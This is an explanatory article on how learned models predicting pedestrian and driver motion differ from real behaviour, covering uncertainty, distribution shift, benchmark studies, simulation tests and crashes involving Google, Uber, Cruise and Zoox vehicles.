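# The gap between learned models of people and what people do

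## What is a learned human model, and how can it differ from real people?

A human model is software that assigns probabilities to what a person might do next. Engineers usually build one from records of past behaviour, sometimes with parts designed by hand. Robots, driverless cars and other machines that work around people use its predictions to plan their movements. In deployment, meaning use in the world after training and testing, there may be people and situations that are not in the records. The reality gap is the difference between what a human model predicts and what people do where the system operates.

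*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) starts from the premise that "no model is ever perfect". It uses recorded walkers and a simulated drone to stage a scene in which the drone crosses a room while a person walks towards a door. The drone's software stores the door's position and models people as taking the shortest path to their destination, so it predicts a straight line and plans a path close beside it. The person instead steps around spilled coffee, into the space the drone was about to use. Anyone in the room would have expected the sidestep, but the software has no record of the spill and so gives the sidestep a very low probability.

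Cameras or other sensors record how people move, and a training procedure fits the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to the recordings. In use, the model takes in the person's last few positions, often with a map of the surroundings, and returns probabilities for where the person will be over the next seconds. The robot's planner, which chooses the robot's actions, checks candidate paths against those probabilities, rejects the ones that carry too much risk and passes the best of the rest to the motors. Fisac and colleagues set the limit at a 1 percent chance of collision, calculated from the model's probabilities. If the model is wrong about the person, the real risk differs from the calculated one even though the planner's arithmetic is correct.

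A worse forecast changes what the robot does, but not in simple proportion. Researchers commonly score forecasts by displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports trials at two sites in which people shared a confined space with a robot that ran different predictors. The predictors' displacement errors clearly differed, and the robot drove differently with each. With one it was efficient but "essentially blind", and with another it was cautious because the forecasts were poor. Yet lower error did not make the people, or the people and robot together, more productive. In a survey of the field, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that a better prediction module does not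 necessarily make a better system.

### Two ways to model a person

The model in the coffee scene is goal-based. It assumes that the person has a goal, scores each possible action by how well it serves that goal, and gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability. In the drone's case, the goal is a point on the floor and shorter walks score higher, so a step straight towards the point gets the highest probability. Designers can write the goal and the scoring rule by hand, or estimate them from recorded behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain people's actions.

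A goal-based model can predict how people will move through a room where nobody has ever been recorded, provided that it has a map and a list of likely destinations. It does badly when a person isn't heading for any destination on the list. Fisac and colleagues give the examples of someone looking for a misplaced object and someone pacing while on the phone. The model has to treat both as taking an inefficient route to a listed destination.

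A trajectory predictor forecasts a person's or vehicle's future positions from recent positions and surroundings, without any stated purpose. Today it is usually a neural network fitted directly to recorded paths. Training hides the end of each path, compares the network's forecast with what actually happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Wang and colleagues write that these networks dominate the standard benchmarks and learn complicated patterns that hand-written rules miss. What they can learn depends on the recordings. If nobody in the recordings walked past a spill, or if the network receives no information about the floor, its forecast for the coffee scene may well be the same straight line.

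Many systems mix the two approaches, and both are limited because most of what drives a person's path can't be observed directly. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) lists these influences as the person's own goal, the people around them, their relations with those people, social rules, and the layout of the place. The survey also assumes throughout that people move in a goal-directed and non-erratic way, since otherwise the prediction problem would be much harder or would lack a clear answer. This is a reasonable working assumption, but a deployed system will sometimes encounter people who don't move that way.

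### Unpredictability and model error

A surprising action does not by itself show that a model is wrong. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2024) gives the example of a car at a T-junction that is equally likely to turn left or right. A model that assigns each turn a probability of one half is correct, but it can't predict which way a particular car will turn, and more data won't improve it. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who may cross at the crosswalk or continue along the pavement. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and better data, inputs or models can reduce it.

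Whether behavior is unpredictable depends on what inputs the model receives. If the sensors picked them up, an indicator light on the car at the T-junction or the direction of a pedestrian's gaze would remove most of the uncertainty about what the driver or pedestrian will do next. Some variation would remain even with very good sensors. Wang and colleagues point out that people who share a goal still carry out the movement differently because of distraction, habit or a momentary change of mind.

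Statisticians can put numbers on the split. A common score for a probability forecast is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened. An event forecast at 0.90 costs 0.11 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and one forecast at 0.05 costs 3.00. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, use a known result: the expected loss divides exactly into a part that even a perfect forecast would incur and an excess that comes from forecasting the wrong probabilities. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's. For the log loss,

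cross-entropy(P, Q) = entropy(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

The expected loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ P(a) ln Q(a), summed over the possible actions a, where P is the true distribution and Q is the forecast. The entropy, −Σ P(a) ln P(a), is the part of this loss that no forecast can avoid. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)], which measures the reality gap. It is zero when the forecast matches the truth and positive otherwise.

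Suppose the person in the room can go straight, step left or step right, and that engineers trained the model on a clear floor, where it was accurate. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast, everywhere | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| What people do on a clear floor | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| What people do near the spill | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

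On the clear floor, the forecast matches the behaviour, so the KL term is zero and the expected loss equals the entropy, 0.39 nats. Near the spill, the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.11 + 0.60 × 3.00 + 0.10 × 3.00, or 2.13 nats. Of this, 0.90 nats is the entropy of people's behaviour, which no forecast from the same inputs could avoid, and the other 1.23 is the KL term, the gap between the forecast and the behaviour.

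So the loss rises by 1.74 nats, but about 0.50 of that rise occurs because people near a spill are harder to predict than people on a clear floor. Anyone who compares only the two totals will attribute too much of the rise to the model. Still, the trained model does considerably worse near the spill than a forecast of one third for each direction, which needs no training and would have a loss of 1.10 nats there, because the trained model is overconfident. A planner that accepts up to a 10 percent chance of meeting the person would send the robot past on the left, where the model predicts people will go 5 percent of the time but they actually go 60 percent of the time.

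None of this shows in the forecast itself. Hofman and colleagues observe that a single set of probabilities expresses uncertainty about what will happen but not about the probabilities themselves. One sidestep to the left does not reveal the error either, because the model already gives it a one in twenty chance. Only repeated observations can distinguish an unlikely outcome from a bad model. The problem is worst in new scenes, where it matters most. According to Wang and colleagues, current motion predictors often understate their uncertainty in these scenes and overstate it in familiar ones.

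### Where the gap comes from

The gap can arise in four ways. The model may leave out something that drives the behaviour, like the coffee. The people or the place may differ from those in the recordings, as when a driverless car moves to a city with unfamiliar junctions and other driving customs. Behaviour may change over time, as it did in three American cities where pedestrians walked 15 percent faster in 2010 than in 1980. And people may react to the system itself, as when a driver brakes because a driverless car has nudged towards their lane.

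*Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* (Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used computer vision to analyse footage of four public spaces in New York, Boston and Philadelphia, shot in 1979–80 and again in 2008–10. Between the two periods, walking speed rose 15 percent and the number of people lingering fell 14 percent, according to MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find*. If a model used a fixed walking speed of 1 metre per second that was correct in the first period, its predicted position for someone walking 15 percent faster would be 0.6 metres short after four seconds.

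Machine-learning researchers call such cases distribution shift, a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data encountered in deployment. Two forms matter most here, and they can happen at once. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the link from input to behaviour stays the same. For example, there may be more fast walkers, each behaving as fast walkers always did. In concept drift, which Wang and colleagues call concept shift, the link itself changes, so people behave differently in the same recorded situation.

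Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on the model. For a trajectory predictor that estimates a walker's speed from the last few positions, the faster pedestrians of 2010 are a covariate shift, and its predictions may still be good if its recordings included some fast walkers. For the model with the fixed speed, the same change is concept drift. Concept drift can also occur without any change in how individuals behave, if the model lacks data on something that affects the outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model trained on people in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Education affects employment, but the model had no data on it, so the relationship between its inputs and the outcome differed between the two states.

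The labels do not apply outside the range of the training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where the training data contain no examples, they do not determine how behaviour depends on input, so any amount of concept drift is compatible with them. If no recording includes a wet floor, the model will still forecast behaviour on wet floors, but it makes no sense to ask whether that behaviour has changed since training.

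Misspecification is a different fault, in which no setting of the model's parameters describes the true behaviour, whatever the data. For example, a predictor that can output only one path with a bell-shaped spread around it is misspecified for people who pass an obstacle on either side. If half go left and half go right, its best-fitting central path runs through the obstacle. Goal-based models have this problem too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the usual assumptions about how preferences lead to actions, such as that people act optimally or choose better actions more often, and holds that real behaviour is much more complex than any of them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) goes further and claims that a behavioural model entirely free of misspecification will never be realistically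 possible. For a deployed system, it is therefore more useful to ask how large the error is and where it occurs.

### What more data can cure

More data helps when the model can represent the behaviour but has seen too little of it. For example, a predictor might handle ordinary junctions badly in a new city because the city it was trained on had few junctions of that shape. Training it on recordings from the new city should improve its predictions.

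More data helps much less when the model's inputs leave out a cause of people's behavior. In the three-way forecast example, imagine that one walk in twenty passes a spill, and that engineers retrain the model on unlimited walks without including the spill in its inputs. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is then the average over all walks, about 0.87 straight, 0.08 left and 0.05 right. Near a spill, the expected loss falls only from 2.13 to 1.87 nats, and 0.97 nats of that is still gap. The retrained model is right on average but wrong both near spills and away from them. If its inputs included a spill detector, training on the same recordings could bring the gap close to zero.

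Bayesian inference updates beliefs about a model's parameters as observations arrive. When the truth lies outside the set of candidate models, the estimate settles, under fairly general conditions, on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). More data make it settle more firmly on that wrong candidate. Correcting the error requires a different model or a new input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* notes that collecting further features often costs less than gathering enough data from a new site.

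Because people's behavior changes over time, a model needs recent data, and a large archive can make the model less accurate if training gives film from 1980 the same weight as film from last month. Data on how people react to the robot is even harder to collect, because recordings made before the robot arrived contain no such reactions. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to their drone.

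## How much worse do predictions get when conditions change?

The usual test of a trajectory predictor measures how well it handles new scenes of a familiar sort, not how much worse it does when conditions change. Researchers take a large collection of recorded traffic scenes, set aside a random part for testing and train the model on the rest, so the test scenes contain the same mix of roads, crowds and manoeuvres as the training scenes. If one junction in a hundred has an odd shape, so does about one test junction in a hundred, and the model has already been trained on odd junctions.

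Researchers can expose the gap by splitting the same recordings differently. They sort the scenes by some property, such as how crowded they are, hold out the most extreme ones for testing and train on the rest. The sensors, file format and labelling are the same in both parts, so a rise in error has to come from the scenes. But part of the rise may only mean that the held-out scenes are harder for any model.

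### Scoring a forecast

Most predictors return several possible paths, usually six, each with a probability. The commonest score, minADE (minimum average displacement error), uses only the path that turned out closest to the truth:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖yₖ(t) − x(t)‖

Here yₖ(t) is the position on predicted path k at time step t, x(t) is the actual position, and the sum runs over all T steps. The final-error version, minFDE, uses only the distance at the last step. Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the paths comes close enough. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) counts a miss when minFDE exceeds 2 metres. Collision rate measures collisions in the forecast, not real crashes. It is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within a set distance of the path that another road user actually took.

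minFDE is lenient because it scores only the best of six paths and ignores their probabilities. A predictor that gives 2 percent to the path the driver took and 90 percent to a path into another lane gets the same minFDE as one with those two probabilities swapped. Some benchmarks therefore report brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability of the best path. In this example the penalty is 0.96 for the first predictor and 0.01 for the second.

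### Three changes of condition in one dataset

The most systematic re-splitting so far is *ControlledShifts* (August 2026), in which Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues divided about 45,000 scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo's Open Motion Dataset in four ways. One split was random. Each of the others held back about 15 percent of the scenes because they were unusual in one respect: many irrelevant road users, high risk to the vehicle at the centre of the scene, or an atypical road layout. The team trained five predictors on each split. AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR are transformers, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to each other. The fifth is a deliberately naive network that receives only the vehicle's own past path, with no map and no other road users.

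The table gives the average change in minFDE from familiar to held-out scenes, and in the last column the average change in collision rate.

| Held-out scenes | Naive predictor | Four transformers | All five | Collision rate, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | +1.2% | +0.4% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users | +12.3% | +23.3% | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Safety-critical | +3.0% | +12.9% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
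| Unfamiliar road layouts | −4.6% | +17.4% | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Accuracy barely drops on the random split, but it clearly drops in the other three rows. The naive predictor helps explain this loss. Because it uses so little information, changes in its error roughly measure how hard the vehicle's path itself is to predict.

The road-layout result is the clearest. The held-out layouts are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, and the naive predictor does slightly better on them, while all four transformers do worse. The paths are, if anything, easier to extrapolate, so the transformers' drop in accuracy must come from what they had learned about maps and traffic on more complicated roads.

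The result for irrelevant road users is harder to interpret because two things change at once. Human annotators had marked which road users affect the central vehicle's behaviour. Navarro and colleagues held back the scenes with the most unmarked road users for testing, then deleted those road users from the input. A predictor that had learned which road users matter should give the same forecast with or without the unmarked ones. But the naive predictor never receives other road users, so the deletion can't affect it, and its error still rose by 12 percent. Perhaps half of the transformers' 23 percent increase therefore comes from harder scenes. The collision rate may also have fallen simply because deleting most of the traffic leaves fewer paths to run into.

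Of the three conditions, safety-critical scenes produced the smallest rise in final error but the only rise in collision rate, from about 5 percent of scenes to 6 percent. The average miss rate rose by only 2 percent. Tight scenes leave less room for error, so a forecast can be nearly as accurate as usual in metres and still run through another vehicle.

### Why the best predictors look the least stable

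Navarro and colleagues also condense the results into two scores, quality and stability. Both divide a reference error by the evaluated predictor's error, so higher is better. The reference for quality is the naive predictor's error on the same scenes, and for stability it is the evaluated predictor's error on the random split. Each score is the geometric mean of the ratios for familiar and held-out scenes.

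The rankings for quality and stability are almost reversed. Wayformer ranks first of five on quality but fourth on stability, AutoBot ranks second on quality but last on stability, and the naive predictor ranks last on quality but first on stability. This is partly because the same increase in error is a smaller percentage when the original error is large. When conditions shifted to scenes with many irrelevant road users, Wayformer's final error grew by 0.52 metres, from 2.43 to 2.94, a rise of 21 percent. The naive predictor's error grew by 1.39 metres, but from 11.36, so the rise was only 12 percent. The other reason is that a predictor that ignores maps and traffic can't learn anything false about them. For someone choosing a predictor, the error in the new conditions matters more than the percentage change, and every transformer had a much lower error than the naive predictor in every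 split.

On the random split, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR all produced more colliding forecasts than the naive network, and only AutoBot produced fewer.

These figures come from one dataset, and the percentages depend on how extreme the held-back scenes are, so they don't carry over to any particular city. Limited computing power also led the team to cut MTR from 60 million parameters to 27 million. They trained each model only once per split, which is probably the most serious limit. The naive predictor's final error is about 10.6 metres on the random split but about 8 metres on both parts of the road-layout split, although both splits divide the same scenes. Differences between the scenes can hardly explain that gap, so repeated training runs might well change the other numbers too.

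*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025), an earlier study on the same Waymo data, grouped scenes by what the vehicle was doing and, separately, by what the traffic around it was doing. MTR's error rose by 5.0 percent on average for new combinations of familiar groups, and by 14.7 percent when at least one of the groups was missing from training. The two test sets were about equally hard for a simple extrapolation method, so the difference comes from what was in the model's training data. Predictors apparently still work fairly well when familiar elements appear in new combinations.

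Stoler and colleagues then added a second training task, predicting how difficult each scene is, and a small module that recombines learned skills. They report that the gaps shrank to 2.8 percent for new combinations and 11.5 percent for missing groups. However, they measure both gaps against the original model's error on familiar scenes, and the new model also improved on those scenes. Measured against the new model's own error there, the gap is about 7 percent for new combinations, which is larger than before, and about 13 percent for missing groups. The new model has lower error on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, but it isn't clearly more robust.

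Measuring these errors requires knowing afterwards where people went. Noticing unfamiliar conditions while driving is a separate problem. The method in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised the chance of ranking an unfamiliar scene as less familiar than a familiar one from 56.8 to 71.0 percent.

### The constant-velocity baseline

Neural networks showed the same weakness when predicting how pedestrians move. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared them with a rule that needs no training, which is that a person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. The team used recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, training the networks on four places and testing them on the fifth. Over a forecast of 4.8 seconds, the rule had an average error of 0.39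 metres and a final error of 0.83 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.91 metres for the best network that gave a single forecast.

Outside a hotel, one of the five places, most people walked up or down the camera image, while in the other four most walked across it. A standard recurrent network had learned the usual direction, across the image, so its predictions for the hotel were off by 2.91 metres on average, compared with 0.27 metres for the constant-velocity rule. The networks had learned the layout of the training scenes from people's paths, without being given a map.

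Learning is still useful despite this result. In recent tests on road traffic, networks have far lower displacement errors than rules like constant velocity. But the result made constant velocity a standard baseline, and a network that can't beat it in a new place has probably learned the patterns of the place where it was trained rather than how people walk.

### Does accuracy on recordings predict good driving?

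Recordings can't show how a forecast error affects the driving, because the vehicle's path in a recording is fixed. Researchers instead use simulators, where the planner acts on each forecast and the next forecast starts from the vehicle's new position. The test is closed loop if the other road users also respond to the vehicle.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired seven predictors, plus an oracle that knew exactly what everyone else would do, with two planners in 50 simulated scenes where the vehicle's path conflicted with someone else's. The vehicle could react to other road users, but they replayed their recorded movements whatever it did. Even so, the predictors ranked differently on driving performance than on prediction error. A version of MTR with 86 percent fewer parameters had higher errors than the original on recordings, yet the vehicle drove as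 well with it under one planner and better under the other.

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of predictor. The simpler planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. With it, the vehicle collided in 6 of the 50 scenes even when the oracle supplied the forecasts. The more elaborate planner prepares for several possible paths and delays committing to one. With that planner, the vehicle collided in one scene when the small MTR supplied the forecasts and in four when the full-sized MTR did. A difference of three scenes is weak evidence that the small model is safer. The evidence for a difference between the planners is stronger, because the elaborate one had fewer collisions with every predictor.

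Comparisons of complete driving systems suggest the same. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems that plan the vehicle's own path. These systems don't forecast other people's movements, but displacement error is the usual measure for them too. Across seven systems, lower error went with a higher simulated driving score, but the rank correlation was only −0.36 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The system with the lowest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score. This is weak evidence that there is no relationship, because a sample of seven could easily miss a moderate one. A composite score for collisions, staying on the road and making progress correlated much more strongly with driving score, at 0.90 across eight systems.

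*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the mismatch between prediction error on a dataset and driving performance. The study ran eight predictors with two planners in a simulator whose pedestrians, cyclists and drivers respond to the vehicle. Average error on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with driving performance, but average error measured during the simulated drives correlated strongly with it. Changing the predictor changes how the vehicle drives and therefore how other people respond, so the predictor faces situations that the dataset doesn't contain. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0 percent of the mismatch to this effect with one planner and 70.3 percent with the other. These percentages overlap with the contributions of other factors. Scoring several predicted paths instead of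 one also removed much of the mismatch, and with one planner the separate contributions add up to more than 100 percent.

The predictors' computing speed also affected the driving. With the simulator running in real time, the constant-velocity rule produced the best driving of the eight predictors. It takes about a millisecond per forecast, while the slowest predictor takes a quarter of a second, and the planner has to wait for the forecast. When the researchers slowed the simulator to allow thirty times as much computing time, constant velocity fell to third place.

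In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of driving and found that errors on recordings and failures in simulation fell together as they used more computing power for training. This is compatible with the earlier studies, which, they point out, compared models that differed in design, size and training objective all at once, whereas theirs varied only the scale of one design. A lower error is a good sign when comparing models of the same design, but a small difference in error between designs is little help in predicting which will drive better. Some of the agreement is also built into the measure of failure. A simulated drive fails if it causes a collision, but also if the vehicle gets much further or much less far than the human driver did, which a model that closely imitates recorded drivers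 will naturally avoid.

### Do more data and larger models shrink the gap?

They certainly shrink the total error. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the training loss falls along a predictable curve as computing power grows. For each tenfold increase, the best use of it is a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many training examples. But the curve flattens, and it fits better with a constant added:

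L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the computing power used for training, a and b are fitted numbers, with b negative, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. L∞ could be the entropy of human driving, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect more ordinary causes, including the limited dataset and the basic set of inputs. If they're right, better inputs could reduce it. Their study doesn't test conditions held out of training, so it doesn't show whether error falls as fast in unfamiliar scenes as in familiar ones.

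Feng and colleagues come closer to that question. They converted three public collections of driving recordings to a common format, trained predictors on each one and tested them on all three. These are the brier-minFDE values for MTR:

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 paths) | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
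| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Testing a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on can more than double its error. Some of the increase may come from differences in how each company collected and labelled its data, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with AutoBot on cities within a single dataset. When trained on Pittsburgh, AutoBot had an error of 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. When trained on Singapore, it had an error of 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

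Variety in the training data helps, as well as volume. When Feng and colleagues cut every dataset to 30,000 paths, AutoBot still transferred best when trained on the Waymo data, which have about twice the share of turns. Training on all three datasets helped most with rare manoeuvres. On nuScenes, MTR's score for right-hand U-turns, where lower is better, fell from 8.13 to 2.98. But its score fell only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the scenes that a simple extrapolation got most wrong.

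The last row of the table is also a weak test of how well a model predicts in new places, because that model was trained on all three collections, including the places where it was tested. Its good scores show that covering a place in training works. Bouzidi and colleagues trained models on four collections and tested them on a fifth that was not used in training. Wayformer's minADE rose from 0.50 to 0.57 metres and MTR's from 0.60 to 0.64, much smaller losses in accuracy than earlier studies had found. In the fifth collection's 50 scenes with conflicting paths, the errors were 0.87 metres for Wayformer and 0.94 for MTR. Broad training data seem to help more with a change of place than with a change to difficult interactions.

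The larger models did no better than the smaller ones on the fifth collection, although on familiar data the full MTR beat its reduced version by 0.04 metres and the full Wayformer beat its own by 0.03. Leaderboard places are decided by even smaller differences. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* reports that the top two entries on Waymo's leaderboard are 0.01 metres apart in minADE, and that testing across datasets remains largely unexplored. In *ControlledShifts*, Wayformer's error on the same measure rose by 0.21 metres when it was moved to scenes with many irrelevant road users.

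## What happens on the road when a prediction about a driver or pedestrian is wrong?

In the crashes that companies and investigators have linked to prediction, the errors were larger than those that separate predictors on a leaderboard. The software wrongly predicted that a bus would yield, that a car would turn or pull out, or that a woman crossing the road was standing still.

Most of the public evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when they find a safety defect. For driverless cars the remedy is a software update, which the company has usually installed across its fleet before it files. Companies write the reports themselves and seldom describe how the car predicts what people will do. It is often impossible to tell whether a prediction came from a neural network, a hand-written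 rule or a mix of the two, so the crashes are evidence about models of people in general, not specifically learned ones.

### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, was preparing to turn right from a lane wide enough for two streams of traffic. It had pulled over to the kerb so that cars going straight could pass on its left, but sandbags around a drain ahead forced it to move back towards the middle of the lane, where a city bus was coming up from behind. The software had detected the bus but, in Google's words, "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it", according to The Mercury News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters* (2016). The bus kept going at about 15 mph. The car pulled out at about 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, but nobody was hurt.

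The forecast that the bus would yield was reasonable. The test driver, who was watching the bus in a mirror, also expected it to slow or stop and apparently left the software in control. One bus failing to yield is also weak evidence of a bad model. The plan was easier to fault than the forecast, because pulling out in front of the bus was safe only if the bus yielded, and waiting would have delayed the car by only a few seconds.

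Several weeks earlier, Google had also programmed its cars to hug the kerb before right turns, because a turning car that waits in the middle of the lane holds up everyone behind it. As a result, the cars sometimes had to edge back into traffic passing them within the same lane, which they had presumably seldom done before. Tran and colleagues later measured a similar effect in simulation. After the crash, Google adjusted the software across its fleet.

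### A pedestrian whose path the software never predicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published an almost moment-by-moment record of the software's forecasts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

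The software sorted each detected object into a class: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", which it treated as static, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If it had steadily classed someone as a pedestrian, though, it might still predict a crossing from their velocity. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

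It never classed the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
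| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For about four seconds, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, either standing still or moving along the next lane. The constant-velocity rule needs only a few past positions and would probably have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane, but the software discarded those positions each time it changed its classification of her.

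Uber's software could have stopped the car without human help if it had predicted the woman's crossing at least about 2.1 seconds before impact. It first detected her 3.5 seconds before that deadline. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph covers about 26 metres while braking builds to its limit and another 16 metres before it stops. At its original speed, it would cover those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds.

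The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would only sound an alert and begin slowing the car gradually. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

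The designers had left crossings away from crosswalks out of the list of goals, and further recordings would not have added them. Uber's test vehicles had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. The failure is therefore closer to misspecification than to a shortage of data.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than faulty prediction. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

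Uber then changed the predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, kept the Volvo's own braking system on and put a second operator in each car. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and braked in time. But Uber's engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid, and part of the improvement came from better classification, so the simulation is limited evidence that the new prediction rules work in general.

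### When the evasive action depends on the forecast

In Mountain View and Tempe, the software failed to predict a conflict. Predicting a conflict that never comes can also be dangerous, because the car brakes or steers to avoid it. In two later crashes, that response helped cause the collision.

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car run by the company Cruise was making an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard mid-turn to avoid a front-end collision. But the other driver moved out of the right-turn lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

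Cruise wrote that the software had to decide between two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. That comparison depended on predicting what the other car would do. Stopping made sense if the other car was going to turn, but if it went straight, the Cruise car would be stopped in its path. The other car's lane suggested it would turn, but its speed made a turn less likely. At 40 mph, even a curve with a radius of 20 metres requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.6 g, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake sharply first. The police found the other driver most at fault, but a model of human drivers also has to predict the behaviour of those who break the rules.

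Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With only one crash, the rate is very uncertain. Under the usual statistical model for rare events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to about one in 5 million. The figure also leaves out wrong predictions that didn't lead to a collision. The software may have predicted many turns that other drivers never made, when no car was close enough to hit.

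Cruise suspended unprotected left turns and shrank the area in which its cars operated. On 6 July it released new software with better predictions. By Cruise's assessment, this software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed it because NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public. The number of recalls is therefore an unreliable measure of prediction failures, because a company's decision to file can depend on a conversation with the regulator.

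On 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi with nobody on board collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), at speeds above 40 mph the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway at right angles to the road would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi could then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time when the other vehicle stopped instead. Zoox does not describe the exact manoeuvre in Las Vegas, but the robotaxi presumably planned a path that avoided where it expected the car to be.

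For a second or two, a driver who is about to pull out of a driveway can look the same as one who is going to wait. If the forecast includes both possibilities, a cautious planner can slow down until the driver's intention is clear, but it has no reason to slow down if the forecast is that the driver will almost certainly wait.

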